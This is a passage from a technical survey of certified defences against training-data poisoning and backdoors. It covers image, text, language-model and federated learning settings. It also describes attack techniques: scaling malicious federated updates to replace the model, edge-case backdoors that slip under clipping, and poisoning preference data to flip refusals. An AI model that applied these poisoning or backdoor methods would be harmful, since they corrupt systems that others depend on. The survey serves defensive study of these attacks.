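A defender can also limit a poisoned example's influence without adding noise. In partition aggregation, the defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned example reaches only one model. Against attackers who can change whole examples, this generally certifies more changes than noise does, and it has no sampling error. But each model learns from only a small share of the data.

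### One example, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a hash function to assign each training example to a part. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder as the part's number. This number depends only on the example, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. They also sort the examples and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model. An inserted or deleted example can therefore change only one model's vote.

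In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of at least $2k+1$ votes therefore certifies $k$ changes. If 100 models vote 90 to 10, the lead is 80, which certifies 39 insertions or deletions but not 40, because 40 could produce a tie.

An altered example counts as two changes, because its new pixel values may move it to a different part. One part then loses an example and another gains one. The vote of 90 to 10 therefore certifies robustness to only 19 altered examples.

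The proof assumes that the attacker can make an affected model predict anything, so it covers wrong labels and triggers of any size in the training data. Like RAB's certificate, it treats the test input as fixed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the defense protects against backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

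Splitting the training data into more parts can give the vote a larger margin, but it leaves less data for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, where the radius is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
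| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On MNIST, models that are wrong half the time still produce an accurate vote, because their errors are spread over many digits. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowers both accuracy and the radius. With 1,000 parts, accuracy is only 44.5%, so no radius covers half the test images.

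If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, provided it uses labels only from its own part. Levine and Feizi train one feature extractor on the unlabelled images and share it among the models. They also assign the images to parts without using the labels, so a flipped label affects one vote instead of two. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate and certified half the test images against 392 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues' label noise method certified images against up to 175 flips.

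The difference is larger on MNIST 1/7, where a specialized form of the method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of them against 5,952 flips, almost half the labels. The best label-noise result was 63.8% at 2,000 flips. The two digits probably look different enough that a model can separate them with almost no labels.

### Random subsampling

Bagging, an older way to combine models, trains each one on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) treats this sampling as the noise in randomized smoothing. Each model trains on $k$ examples drawn with replacement from the $n$ in the dataset. If the attacker has altered $r$ examples, a sample contains none of them with probability $(1-r/n)^k$.

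Only models whose samples contain an altered example can change their votes. In the worst case, all of them move from the top class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

$$1-\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^k < \frac{p_A-p_B}{2}.$$

For 60,000 examples, samples of 100, and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this certifies 305 altered examples. With the same vote shares, partition aggregation with 600 parts of 100 examples would certify only 119. Part of the difference arises because partition aggregation counts each altered example twice. The rest arises because an attacker can place each poisoned example in a different part, while random samples often contain several poisoned examples at once, so some of them add nothing to the attack. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible without further assumptions about how the models learn.

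Jia and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 1,000 models. With samples of 100 images, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% at 100 changed examples.

They also compared bagging with two noise-based methods on MNIST 1/7. At 50 changed examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while both noise methods had 0%. This comparison overstates how poorly noise does. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* introduced one of the methods, and its radius counts changed values. Each example has 785 values, so covering 50 examples would have required a radius of 39,250. The other method used Ma and colleagues' theorem for a single private model with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. After 50 changes, that theorem divides the guaranteed accuracy by at least $e^{15}$, or about three million. Newer privacy accounting gives much larger certificates for voting ensembles.

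### Tighter bounds on the same vote

Partition aggregation assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote away from the winner, even though some models never voted for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this overestimate by using each example to train several models. It splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, sending each part to $d$ of them. Each model is still trained on about $1/k$ of the data, and each example still reaches $1/k$ of the models.

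The advantage comes from knowing how each group of $d$ models voted. If four models train on a part, and three voted for the winner and one for the runner-up, poisoning that part can move only three votes. The lead then falls by at most six, rather than the eight possible if all four had voted for the winner. For each attack size, the certificate adds up the largest such drops. At the same clean accuracy, the method certified up to 3.1 percentage points more test images on MNIST and 3.9 on CIFAR-10, but it required $d$ times as many models.

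Wang and colleagues also compared partition aggregation with random subsampling on CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned examples, partition aggregation certified more than 46% of test images correctly, and subsampling certified less than 40%. With 20, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The comparison is rough because the subsampling certificates also cover altered examples, which partition aggregation would count twice.

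Run-off election, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, changes the voting rule instead. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, where every model votes for one of them. Models that first voted for an eliminated class can add to the winner's margin. The method requires no extra training.

Another improvement is to certify many predictions together rather than one at a time. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many predictions one poisoned dataset could change at once. They also replace random subsampling with hash-based subsampling, which limits how many models train on each example.

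### Splitting against noise

Most published results use different units, so they can't be ranked directly. The next table compares methods on MNIST, but the image-noise result comes from an easier task with only the digits 0 and 1.

| Method | Changes covered | Certified size | Accuracy on clean test images | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Labels | Fewer than 200 flips for half the images | Below 60% | None trained on noisy labels; votes calculated |
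| Splitting the labels only | Labels | 645 flips for half the images | 93.9% | 3,000 |
| Gaussian image noise (RAB) | Pixels | Total pixel change of 1.5 for 56% of images | 100% | Up to 1,000 |
| Splitting whole examples | Any change to an example | 509 insertions or deletions for half the images | 93.4% | 3,000 |
| Bagging | Any change to an example | 100 changed examples for 91.1% of images | At least 91.1% | 1,000 |

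The number of models is a poor guide to how much compute training takes. Each of the 3,000 models in partition aggregation was trained on only 20 images, which took about 16 seconds. Noise-based methods normally train every model on the whole dataset. Both methods require the defender to run every model at prediction time.

DP-SGD is the closest competitor to partition aggregation because its radius also counts insertions and deletions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* tests both methods with the same pretrained 18-layer network. Partition aggregation used 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 on MNIST. The table below compares the two CIFAR-10 certificates at equal vote shares for two classes. The DP-SGD figures are for 8 epochs of training and use the Gaussian estimate from the previous section.

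| Share of the winning class | Partition aggregation, 100 parts | DP-SGD, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 48 | 49 |
| 0.999 | Not possible with 100 models | 65 |

At equal vote shares, splitting the training data certifies more changes than DP-SGD unless the vote is almost unanimous. In that case DP-SGD can certify more, but it takes several thousand models to show that a vote share is as high as 0.999. On MNIST, splitting the data into 200 parts can certify up to 99 changes, while 1,000 DP-SGD models that all agree would certify about 57 by the same estimate.

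In practice, the two methods won't produce equal vote shares. If CIFAR-10 is split into 100 parts, each model trains on about 500 images without gradient noise, while each DP-SGD model can use all 50,000 images but learns from noisy gradients. Noise is therefore more attractive for tasks that a model cannot learn from a small sample. Longer training favours splitting because it shrinks the DP-SGD radius but doesn't change how many parts a poisoned example can reach.

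### Certificates for a single model

Some methods certify an ordinary training run without noise or voting. For each parameter, Abstract Gradient Training keeps a range that contains every value an attacker could cause. At each step, it calculates the largest and smallest gradients that poisoned data could produce and widens the ranges to include their effects. If every model within the final ranges gives the same prediction, the method certifies that prediction. Researchers have applied the method to energy forecasting, medical imaging and autonomous driving.

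The ranges let an attacker push each parameter to its limit independently, so they include many models that no poisoned dataset could produce. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, note that such bounds tend to loosen as training continues. The bounds can also fail on small datasets, where each example has a large influence. The earlier range-based methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting tested in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

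The exact method avoids this looseness, but all its experiments used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. In a regression task on diabetes progression, it found changes to 50 of 320 target values that made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

Taheri and colleagues aim to certify larger networks and to guarantee accuracy over a whole test set. They train on many poisoned datasets, record how the parameters change during training, and fit a second network to separate safe training runs from unsafe ones. They then put a statistical bound on how often this separation fails on new runs. This guarantee is weaker than the certificates discussed so far, because a low failure rate on sampled runs does not rule out a rare attack designed to succeed.

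### Votes on language-model outputs

Language models are harder to certify because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an attacker changes an early token, all the later votes start from different text. Ghitu and Wicker handle this by having an ensemble vote on each token and certifying the votes in sequence. A whole passage can withstand at least as many changes as its weakest token.

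Keeping every token the same is often unnecessary, since many different answers are harmless. Targeted Partition Aggregation instead calculates how many changes an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 20 models split 9 to 9 between two harmless tokens, with two votes for a harmful one. A single change could decide which harmless token wins. But the harmful token needs six more votes to win outright, because the attacker has to take votes from both harmless tokens.

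Ghitu and Wicker first tested this on a model that chooses software tools for an agent. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes to cause a different valid tool call. This is 0.5% of the data if the attacker only adds or removes examples, but an altered example can again count twice. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

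Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, against 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors could remove most of this delay, but it would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the computations of the earlier layers, which made responses up to 5.9 times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

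A second experiment covered preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour, using three base models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts for which the first token was certified. The first token matters because many attacks replace the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant answer.

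| Guarantee for the first token | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same, ordinary vote | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Stays the same, run-off election | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Is not the chosen harmful token | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Is not the chosen harmful token, certified over 100 prompts together | 100% | 93–99% |

With 20 models, an ordinary vote must be unanimous to certify nine changes, which explains the sharp fall. The last row is much higher because the attacker has to use the same nine changes for all 100 prompts. That row's guarantee covers how many prompts in the batch are safe, but not which ones.

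Longer passages are harder to protect. With one change, the ordinary vote guaranteed an average of only about six unchanged tokens. The guarantee against a specific harmful answer held for 20 to 25 tokens with one change and eight or nine with nine changes. As with RAB, these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data.

### How large are real attacks?

The smallest known attacks fall within these radii. Feature collision can work by altering a single image, which counts as two changes, and partition aggregation certifies half of CIFAR-10's test images against nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker cite backdoors that needed only 0.01% of the training data, and their median tool-calling certificate covers about 0.5%.

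Many standard attacks change more training data than the typical certificate covers. The backdoor used to test STRIP altered 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, which counts as up to 1,200 insertions and deletions. That is more than twice the best median radius. Several attacks in Hong and colleagues' tests of diffusion denoising could alter 500 CIFAR-10 images. Certifying a prediction against 500 altered images would require splitting the training data into at least 2,001 parts of about 25 images each, and accuracy was already below 45% with 1,000 parts.

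An ensemble may still resist attacks beyond its certified radius. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, so almost every part must have contained poison and no certificate applied. The attack's success rate ranged from 1% to 49% on single models, depending on the model and the target, but was always below 6% on the ensembles. Voting may have helped because a poisoned response needs votes from most of the models, but each model also had less data to learn the attack from.

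The most relevant figure for pretraining is the 250 poisoned documents that compromised language models of very different sizes. Certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, so at least 501 models must be pretrained separately, each on about 0.2% of the data. A unanimous vote of the 500 tool-calling models would certify against only 249 inserted documents.

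Larger datasets could nevertheless help the defender. If each model needs a fixed number of documents, ten times as much data allows ten times as many models and a radius about ten times as large, while the attack still uses 250 documents. Each prediction would then require running ten times as many models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes more generally that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

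## Can one certificate cover both the poisoned data and the trigger?

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input. In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) give the example of a malware detector. An attacker adds a distinctive line of code to harmless programs in the training set, so that the model learns to treat the line as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the same line to malware.

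A joint certificate covers both changes. For radii $R$ and $\rho$, it guarantees that $F(D', x') = F(D, x)$ for every training set $D'$ that differs from $D$ in at most $R$ examples and every test input $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$. A model trained on the poisoned data would therefore classify the malware with the added line the same way a model trained on clean data would classify it without the line.

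### Why two separate certificates are not enough

A training-time certificate shows that $F(D', x) = F(D, x)$, and an inference-time certificate shows that $F(D, x') = F(D, x)$. The attack produces $F(D', x')$, which appears in neither equation. To connect the two certificates, a defender would need a training-time certificate at the triggered input $x'$, where the vote may be much closer than at $x$.

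For example, partition aggregation might train 100 models, each of which classifies copies of the test input with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.5$. If the winning class has 90% of the vote, changing 39 training examples can lower its share to 51%, and a trigger of length 0.2 can lower it to 81%. The prediction survives either change alone, but the two together can lower the share to 44%.

A defender can get a valid joint certificate by calculating the worst case for one change, then using that result as the starting point for the other. Starting with the trigger leaves 81%, which is enough to certify against 31 changed examples. Starting with the changed examples certifies only 24. Both figures are valid, so the defender can use the larger one, but the exact answer is 32. Chaining the steps understates robustness because the set of models most vulnerable to one change isn't the set most vulnerable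 to the other.

An attacker who controls training data can also target the inference-time certificate. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that make triggered inputs lose their certified robustness. On MNIST, a defence that removed the 75% of neurons with the lowest average activation restored certified robustness on triggered inputs to only 38%.

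### Subsampling and random flips

BagFlip trains each model on a random sample of $k$ examples, as in bagging. It also randomly changes some of the feature values in these examples and in the test input, and can flip the labels. Bagging alone gives no protection against a changed test input. Without bagging, the noise would have to mask every poisoned example in the training set, which would require too much noise. With bagging, each model usually trains on few poisoned examples, so the noise has to mask only those and the trigger.

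The certified radius is the number of training examples the attacker can alter, for a given limit $s$ on the changes to each one. Zhang and colleagues consider three types of attack:

- The attacker changes up to $s$ features of an example but not its label.
- The attacker makes up to $s$ changes to an example, one of which can be to its label.
- The attacker changes only labels. This version covers no trigger.

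In the first two, the attacker can also change up to $s$ features of the test input. The method needs features with a fixed set of possible values, so Zhang and colleagues rounded the pixel values. The method covers altered examples but not added ones.

To calculate the worst case, BagFlip compares how likely each random outcome is with and without the attack. There are far too many outcomes to list, so it groups them by two numbers: how many poisoned examples the sample contains, and how many more of the noisy values match the poisoned version than the clean one. If pixels are black or white and the noise keeps each with probability 0.8, each additional match raises the outcome's probability with the attack, relative to its probability without it, by a factor of four.

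Another shortcut ignores samples with unusually many poisoned examples. If 0.5% of the data is poisoned and each sample has 150 examples, the probability that a sample contains more than six poisoned examples is about 0.00001. On MNIST, this shortcut reduced the preparation time from 85 hours to 2. Training the 1,000 models took about 16 hours.

The table gives results for attacks that change one value in each poisoned training example and one pixel value in the test image.

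| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Training examples changed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 (one pixel or the label) | 97% | 0.5%, about 65 | 60% |
| Digits 0 and 1 (one pixel) | 99.5% | 3%, about 380 | 91.9% |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes (one pixel value) | 71.7% | 0.2%, about 20 | 29.2% |

Zhang and colleagues compared these figures with two earlier methods. The certificate based on randomly replaced values had a certified accuracy of 0% on the first task at the same attack size, and RAB had 0% on the other two, although RAB treats the test image as fixed. The digit results are a large improvement, but the CIFAR-10 result is less useful than it looks, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% on two classes.

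On all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on EMBER, a malware dataset, the certified radius against backdoors was almost zero. BagFlip's flips also reduce accuracy, so plain bagging is better when the attacker can rewrite whole training images but can't change the test input. On MNIST, with 0.53% of the training images rewritten, bagging certified 61% of test images and BagFlip at most 57%.

### Composing training noise and test noise

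BagFlip's calculation applies only to the kind of noise it uses. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May 2026, gives a general method for combining randomized training with randomized inference.

If both steps use Gaussian noise, the combination is simple. The general theorem of Weber and colleagues already allowed noise on the training set and the test input at once. With two classes, a total training change of length $S$ and a trigger of length $\rho$ leave the prediction unchanged if

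$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2} + \frac{\rho^2}{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}} < \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma_{\text{test}} = 0.5$, a trigger of length 0.2 reduces the largest permitted training change by only about 5%. But other combinations, such as DP-SGD with Gaussian test noise, usually have no formula for this tradeoff, because DP-SGD draws random batches.

The 2026 framework handles these cases numerically. For each step, it finds two simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the step's outputs with and without the attack. For test noise, these are two bell curves whose centres are $\rho$ apart. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Losses from independent steps add up, so the framework can compute the distribution of the total. It rounds so that any error makes the certificate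 smaller.

This distribution gives a privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ for training and inference together. The defender then substitutes this profile into the same vote-share bounds used to certify DP-SGD alone.

For partition aggregation, the framework has a closed form. The vote amounts to picking one of $N$ models at random and showing it a noisy copy of the test input. If the attacker has poisoned $R$ parts, the chance of picking an affected model is $R/N$, and the proof assumes nothing about what that model predicts. Otherwise, only the trigger matters. The combined profile is therefore

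$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon).$$

With Gaussian test noise, two classes and $m = 1 - R/N$, the winning class keeps at least this share of the vote:

$$m\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{m}\right) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example with 100 parts, $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, suppose the attacker changes 32 training examples. In the worst case, each example affects a different model, and all 32 models had voted for the winner. The losing class's 10% then comes entirely from the other 68 models, so the winner has 85.3% of their votes. The trigger can lower that share to 74.2%. The winner still keeps at least 50.4% of the total vote (68% of 74.2%), so the prediction is safe. With 33 changed examples, this bound falls to 49.5%. With no trigger, the certificate covers up to 39 changed examples.

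The theorem counts an altered example as one change, but it counts as two if Levine and Feizi's hash function moves it to a different part.

The next table extends the example to larger triggers. The DP-SGD figures combine the earlier Gaussian estimate for 8 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the test noise, using the square-root formula.

| Vote share and method | No trigger | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
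|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, partition aggregation | 39 | 32 | 21 | 13 |
| 0.9, DP-SGD (estimated) | 27 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.99, partition aggregation | 48 | 47 | 44 | 42 |
| 0.99, DP-SGD (estimated) | 49 | 48 | 46 | 44 |

At a vote share of 0.9, partition aggregation certifies more changes when the trigger is small, and DP-SGD certifies more when it is large. At 0.99, a trigger makes little difference to either method.

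These triggers are still very faint. A length of 0.2 allows a change of only 51 brightness levels to one pixel value. The limit applies only to the test input, but an attacker who uses a visible sticker must put it in the test input as well as the training data.

### Joint experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The joint experiments compared partition aggregation with DP-SGD at several sizes of test perturbation. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 parts and 10 epochs of DP-SGD. On MNIST, they used 100 and 130 parts and 8 epochs of DP-SGD. Even without a trigger, 100 parts can certify at most 49 changes and 130 parts at most 64. The partition models also trained on images with the same amount of noise as the test inputs, so that they could classify those inputs.

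In a second experiment on MNIST, the attacker could add small patterns to up to $R$ training images and make a change of length at most 0.2 to the test image. Training added Gaussian noise to the images as well as to the gradients. The image noise partly hides each pattern, so the proof multiplies DP-SGD's privacy profile by a factor below 1, which is 0.38 when the pattern's length equals the noise's standard deviation.

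That factor is correct for a single pattern. If ten images each carry a pattern of this length, the patterns' combined length is $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, and the same argument gives a factor of 0.89. The published bound uses the smaller factor for any number of images, so it can overstate the certified radius. The overstatement may be modest, because each batch includes only about 0.2% of the training images and patterned ones rarely appear together.

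The paper lists three limits. DP-SGD needs many training runs to estimate the vote, although the defender can do them in advance and in parallel. Computing the certificate takes more computation as $R$ grows. The noise can make the models less accurate. Partition aggregation avoids the first problem, since the defender can reuse the same 100 models with as many noisy copies of the test input as needed. However, the vote share is now an estimate, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

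### Splitting features and words

Another approach divides the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. Each model sees only its own features in training and at inference, so a trigger confined to a few features can affect only a few votes. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this feature partition aggregation. Its certificate is deterministic and covers poisoned training data, altered test inputs and backdoors. The radius is the number of altered features, and the attacker can change those features in any number of training examples.

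*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to text classification. A hash function assigns every word to one of $m$ groups. The method splits each training text into $m$ shorter texts, one for each group, and gives them all the original label. It then trains one classifier on each group's texts. At test time, it splits the text the same way and the classifiers vote.

The same word always goes to the same group, so a trigger of $t$ words can directly affect at most $t$ classifiers, however many training texts contain it. A lead of at least $2t+1$ votes therefore protects the prediction. With three groups and the one-word trigger "cf", for example, two classifiers never receive the trigger and can outvote the third. Some attacks use an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, so the method also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order. This removes information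 about sentence structure, but the classifiers can then no longer use word order to classify the text.

Dividing whole texts among the models works less well here, because backdoor attacks on text often poison many examples. Pei and colleagues found that partition aggregation and bagging could tolerate poisoning in fewer than 1% of the training texts. On SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, one attack that kept the original labels succeeded 17.5% of the time against their method and more than 90% of the time against existing defences without certificates.

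The counting argument does not cover changed labels. If an attacker relabels a text, all $m$ shorter texts get the wrong label, including those without a trigger word. As with RAB, the guarantee then compares two training sets that both contain the attacker's labels.

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) uses random noise instead. It replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms in both the training texts and the test sentence, then applies the same hypothesis-testing argument as other smoothing methods. The paper reports certified accuracies of 73–89% on SST-2 and 66–89% on two datasets of offensive language.

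The proof doesn't support all of these figures. Synonym replacement can hide a trigger that swaps one word for a synonym, but two of the tested attacks insert meaningless words or a whole sentence. Replacing words one for one can't add or remove any, so the noisy versions of a text with the insertion never match those of the text without it. The hypothesis-testing argument therefore gives no certificate for these two attacks.

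## What can be certified when an attacker sends model updates instead of data?

All the certificates so far assume that an honest developer runs the training and that only the data is suspect. In federated learning, the people who hold the data also do much of the training, so an attacker can tamper with the results directly. *CARVY-FL* (2026) defines a malicious client as either a fake client added by an attacker or a real device the attacker has taken over.

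### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning so that phones could train a shared model on photos and typed text without uploading them. In each round of their algorithm, federated averaging, the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and sends back the change in its parameters, called an update. The server adds the weighted average of these updates to the shared model:

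$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i a_i\,(w_i - w_t).$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $w_i$ is client $i$'s version after local training, and $a_i$ is that client's share of the selected clients' total data.

Federated averaging starts every client from the shared model in every round, because averaging the parameters of networks trained from different starting points can give a useless model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on 600 images. The average of two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but fitted the full training set better than either network when they started from the same ones. Starting from the shared model also means that anything one client adds to it reaches all the others.

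### What a malicious client controls

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls a client's data and training procedure. The attacker can also change the trained parameters before sending them and adapt from one round to the next, but can't control how the server combines the updates or what honest clients do.

Averaging dilutes a malicious update, but the attacker can scale it up to compensate. Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and one, the attacker, has trained a backdoored model $X$. The ordinary update $X - w_t$ would move the shared model $w_t$ only a tenth of the way to $X$, so the attacker sends $10(X - w_t)$ instead. Once the shared model has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues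 call this model replacement.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. A single malicious client in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task, and the backdoor then faded gradually. Poisoning only the client's data had no such effect in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20% and poisoning only their data.

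### Why the earlier certificates fail

The server never sees the training data, so it can't flip labels or add noise to images. It can ask the clients to do this, but a malicious client can ignore the request. For example, some versions of federated learning ask clients to apply a random mask to their parameters, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker can skip this step. The attackers in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) skip clipping during local training and only keep their final update within the permitted length.

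DP-SGD has the same weakness if it runs on the clients. Its certificate depends on clipping every example's gradient, but a malicious client can skip the clipping and send an update of any size, even if it has only one poisoned image.

Partition aggregation fails because it relies on each example reaching only one model, while federated averaging mixes every update into a shared model from which all clients then train. To restore that separation, the server would have to train several federated models on different groups of clients, as federated ensembles do.

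The server may not be able to inspect individual updates. Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, because individual updates can leak private data. Even without it, it is hard to tell whether an unusual update is malicious, because honest clients hold very different data and so send very different updates. But the server always controls the shared model, so it can clip the model's parameters and add noise to them.

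### Clipping and weak noise

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tests a simple defence against model replacement. The server clips each client's update to a fixed length, which limits how far an attacker can scale it, and adds a little Gaussian noise to the result.

The dataset contained handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each acting as a client, and 30 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. One malicious client took part in every round, knew the clipping limit and kept its update within it. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 weakened the attack without stopping it, and adding noise weakened it further.

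The defence used by Sun and colleagues has no certificate. They chose an amount of noise that worked in practice, which was less than differential privacy would normally require. They also warned that an attacker might find a more damaging update within the same limit, or do better by planning over several rounds.

The defence was less effective on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiments and found that backdoors on Reddit comments still succeeded 60–70% of the time with clipping. On tweets, the attack succeeded about 43% of the time with clipping alone and 35% with clipping and noise.

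### Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest clients can correct a backdoor if they hold similar examples with the right labels. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore built what they called edge-case backdoors, using inputs that honest clients were unlikely to have. In one experiment, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains planes but none in that airline's colours, so training by honest clients did little to remove the backdoor.

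To get past clipping, the attacker repeatedly pulled the malicious model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model while training it. With well-chosen limits, this attack got past all five defences tested, including clipping and weak noise, when the attacker took part in one round out of ten. Even an attacker who only poisoned the local data could get past clipping, probably by adding a small part of the backdoor each time. Taking part less often slowed the attack but didn't stop it if training continued long enough.

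More noise stopped the backdoor but reduced overall accuracy. Accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary test images. Wang and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, because a defence that suppresses rare examples from attackers also suppresses those from honest users.

They also proved that if small changes to the attacker's chosen inputs can turn them into adversarial examples that fool the model, and the network's internal activations meet a certain condition, then changing the weights of a single layer can install a backdoor for the unaltered inputs. Smaller input changes mean that a smaller weight change is enough, and clipping does little against a backdoor that needs only a small weight change.

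Later attacks also defeated more elaborate defences. FLAME combines clipping and noise with clustering to find suspicious updates, according to *DOPA* (2025). *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 2% malicious clients. An earlier attack succeeded 3% of the time. The new attack succeeded 48% of the time without knowing which defence the server used or seeing the honest updates, and up to 65% of the time with both kinds of information.

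### Adding noise to the shared model

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, turned clipping and noise into the first certified defence against backdoors in federated learning. After averaging the updates in each round, the server does two things:

1. It clips the whole parameter vector of the shared model to a length of at most $C$.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients.

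After the last round, the server clips the model once more and makes 1,000 noisy copies of it, which vote on every test input. The server carries out every step of the defence, so a malicious client can't skip any of them. Unlike RAB, CRFL needs only one training run.

The proof compares two training runs that are identical until the attack, which lasts a single round. In that round, the malicious clients train on data with a trigger in one run and on the same data without the trigger in the other. The proof then bounds how different the two runs can become.

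Suppose there are $m$ malicious clients, each with weight $a$ in the average. A share $q$ of the examples in each of their batches carries a trigger of length $\|\delta\|$. Each client takes $k$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$ and then multiplies its update by a scaling factor $b$. Let $L$ be the most that a training example's gradient can change for each unit of change in the example. The triggers then change the average gradient of a batch by at most $qL\|\delta\|$. These changes build up over the $k$ steps, and after scaling and averaging they move the shared model by at most

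$$S = 2\,m\,a\,b\,k\,\eta\,q\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The noise partly hides this shift. Between two Gaussian clouds whose centres are $S$ apart, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also used in the label-noise certificate, is $S^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Later rounds process both models in the same way, so they can't increase the divergence and may reduce it. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction that could remain at the end. The final vote is safe if the remaining divergence is smaller than

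$$-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right).$$

Solving for the trigger length gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sigma}{m\,a\,b\,k\,\eta\,q\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2\kappa}}.$$

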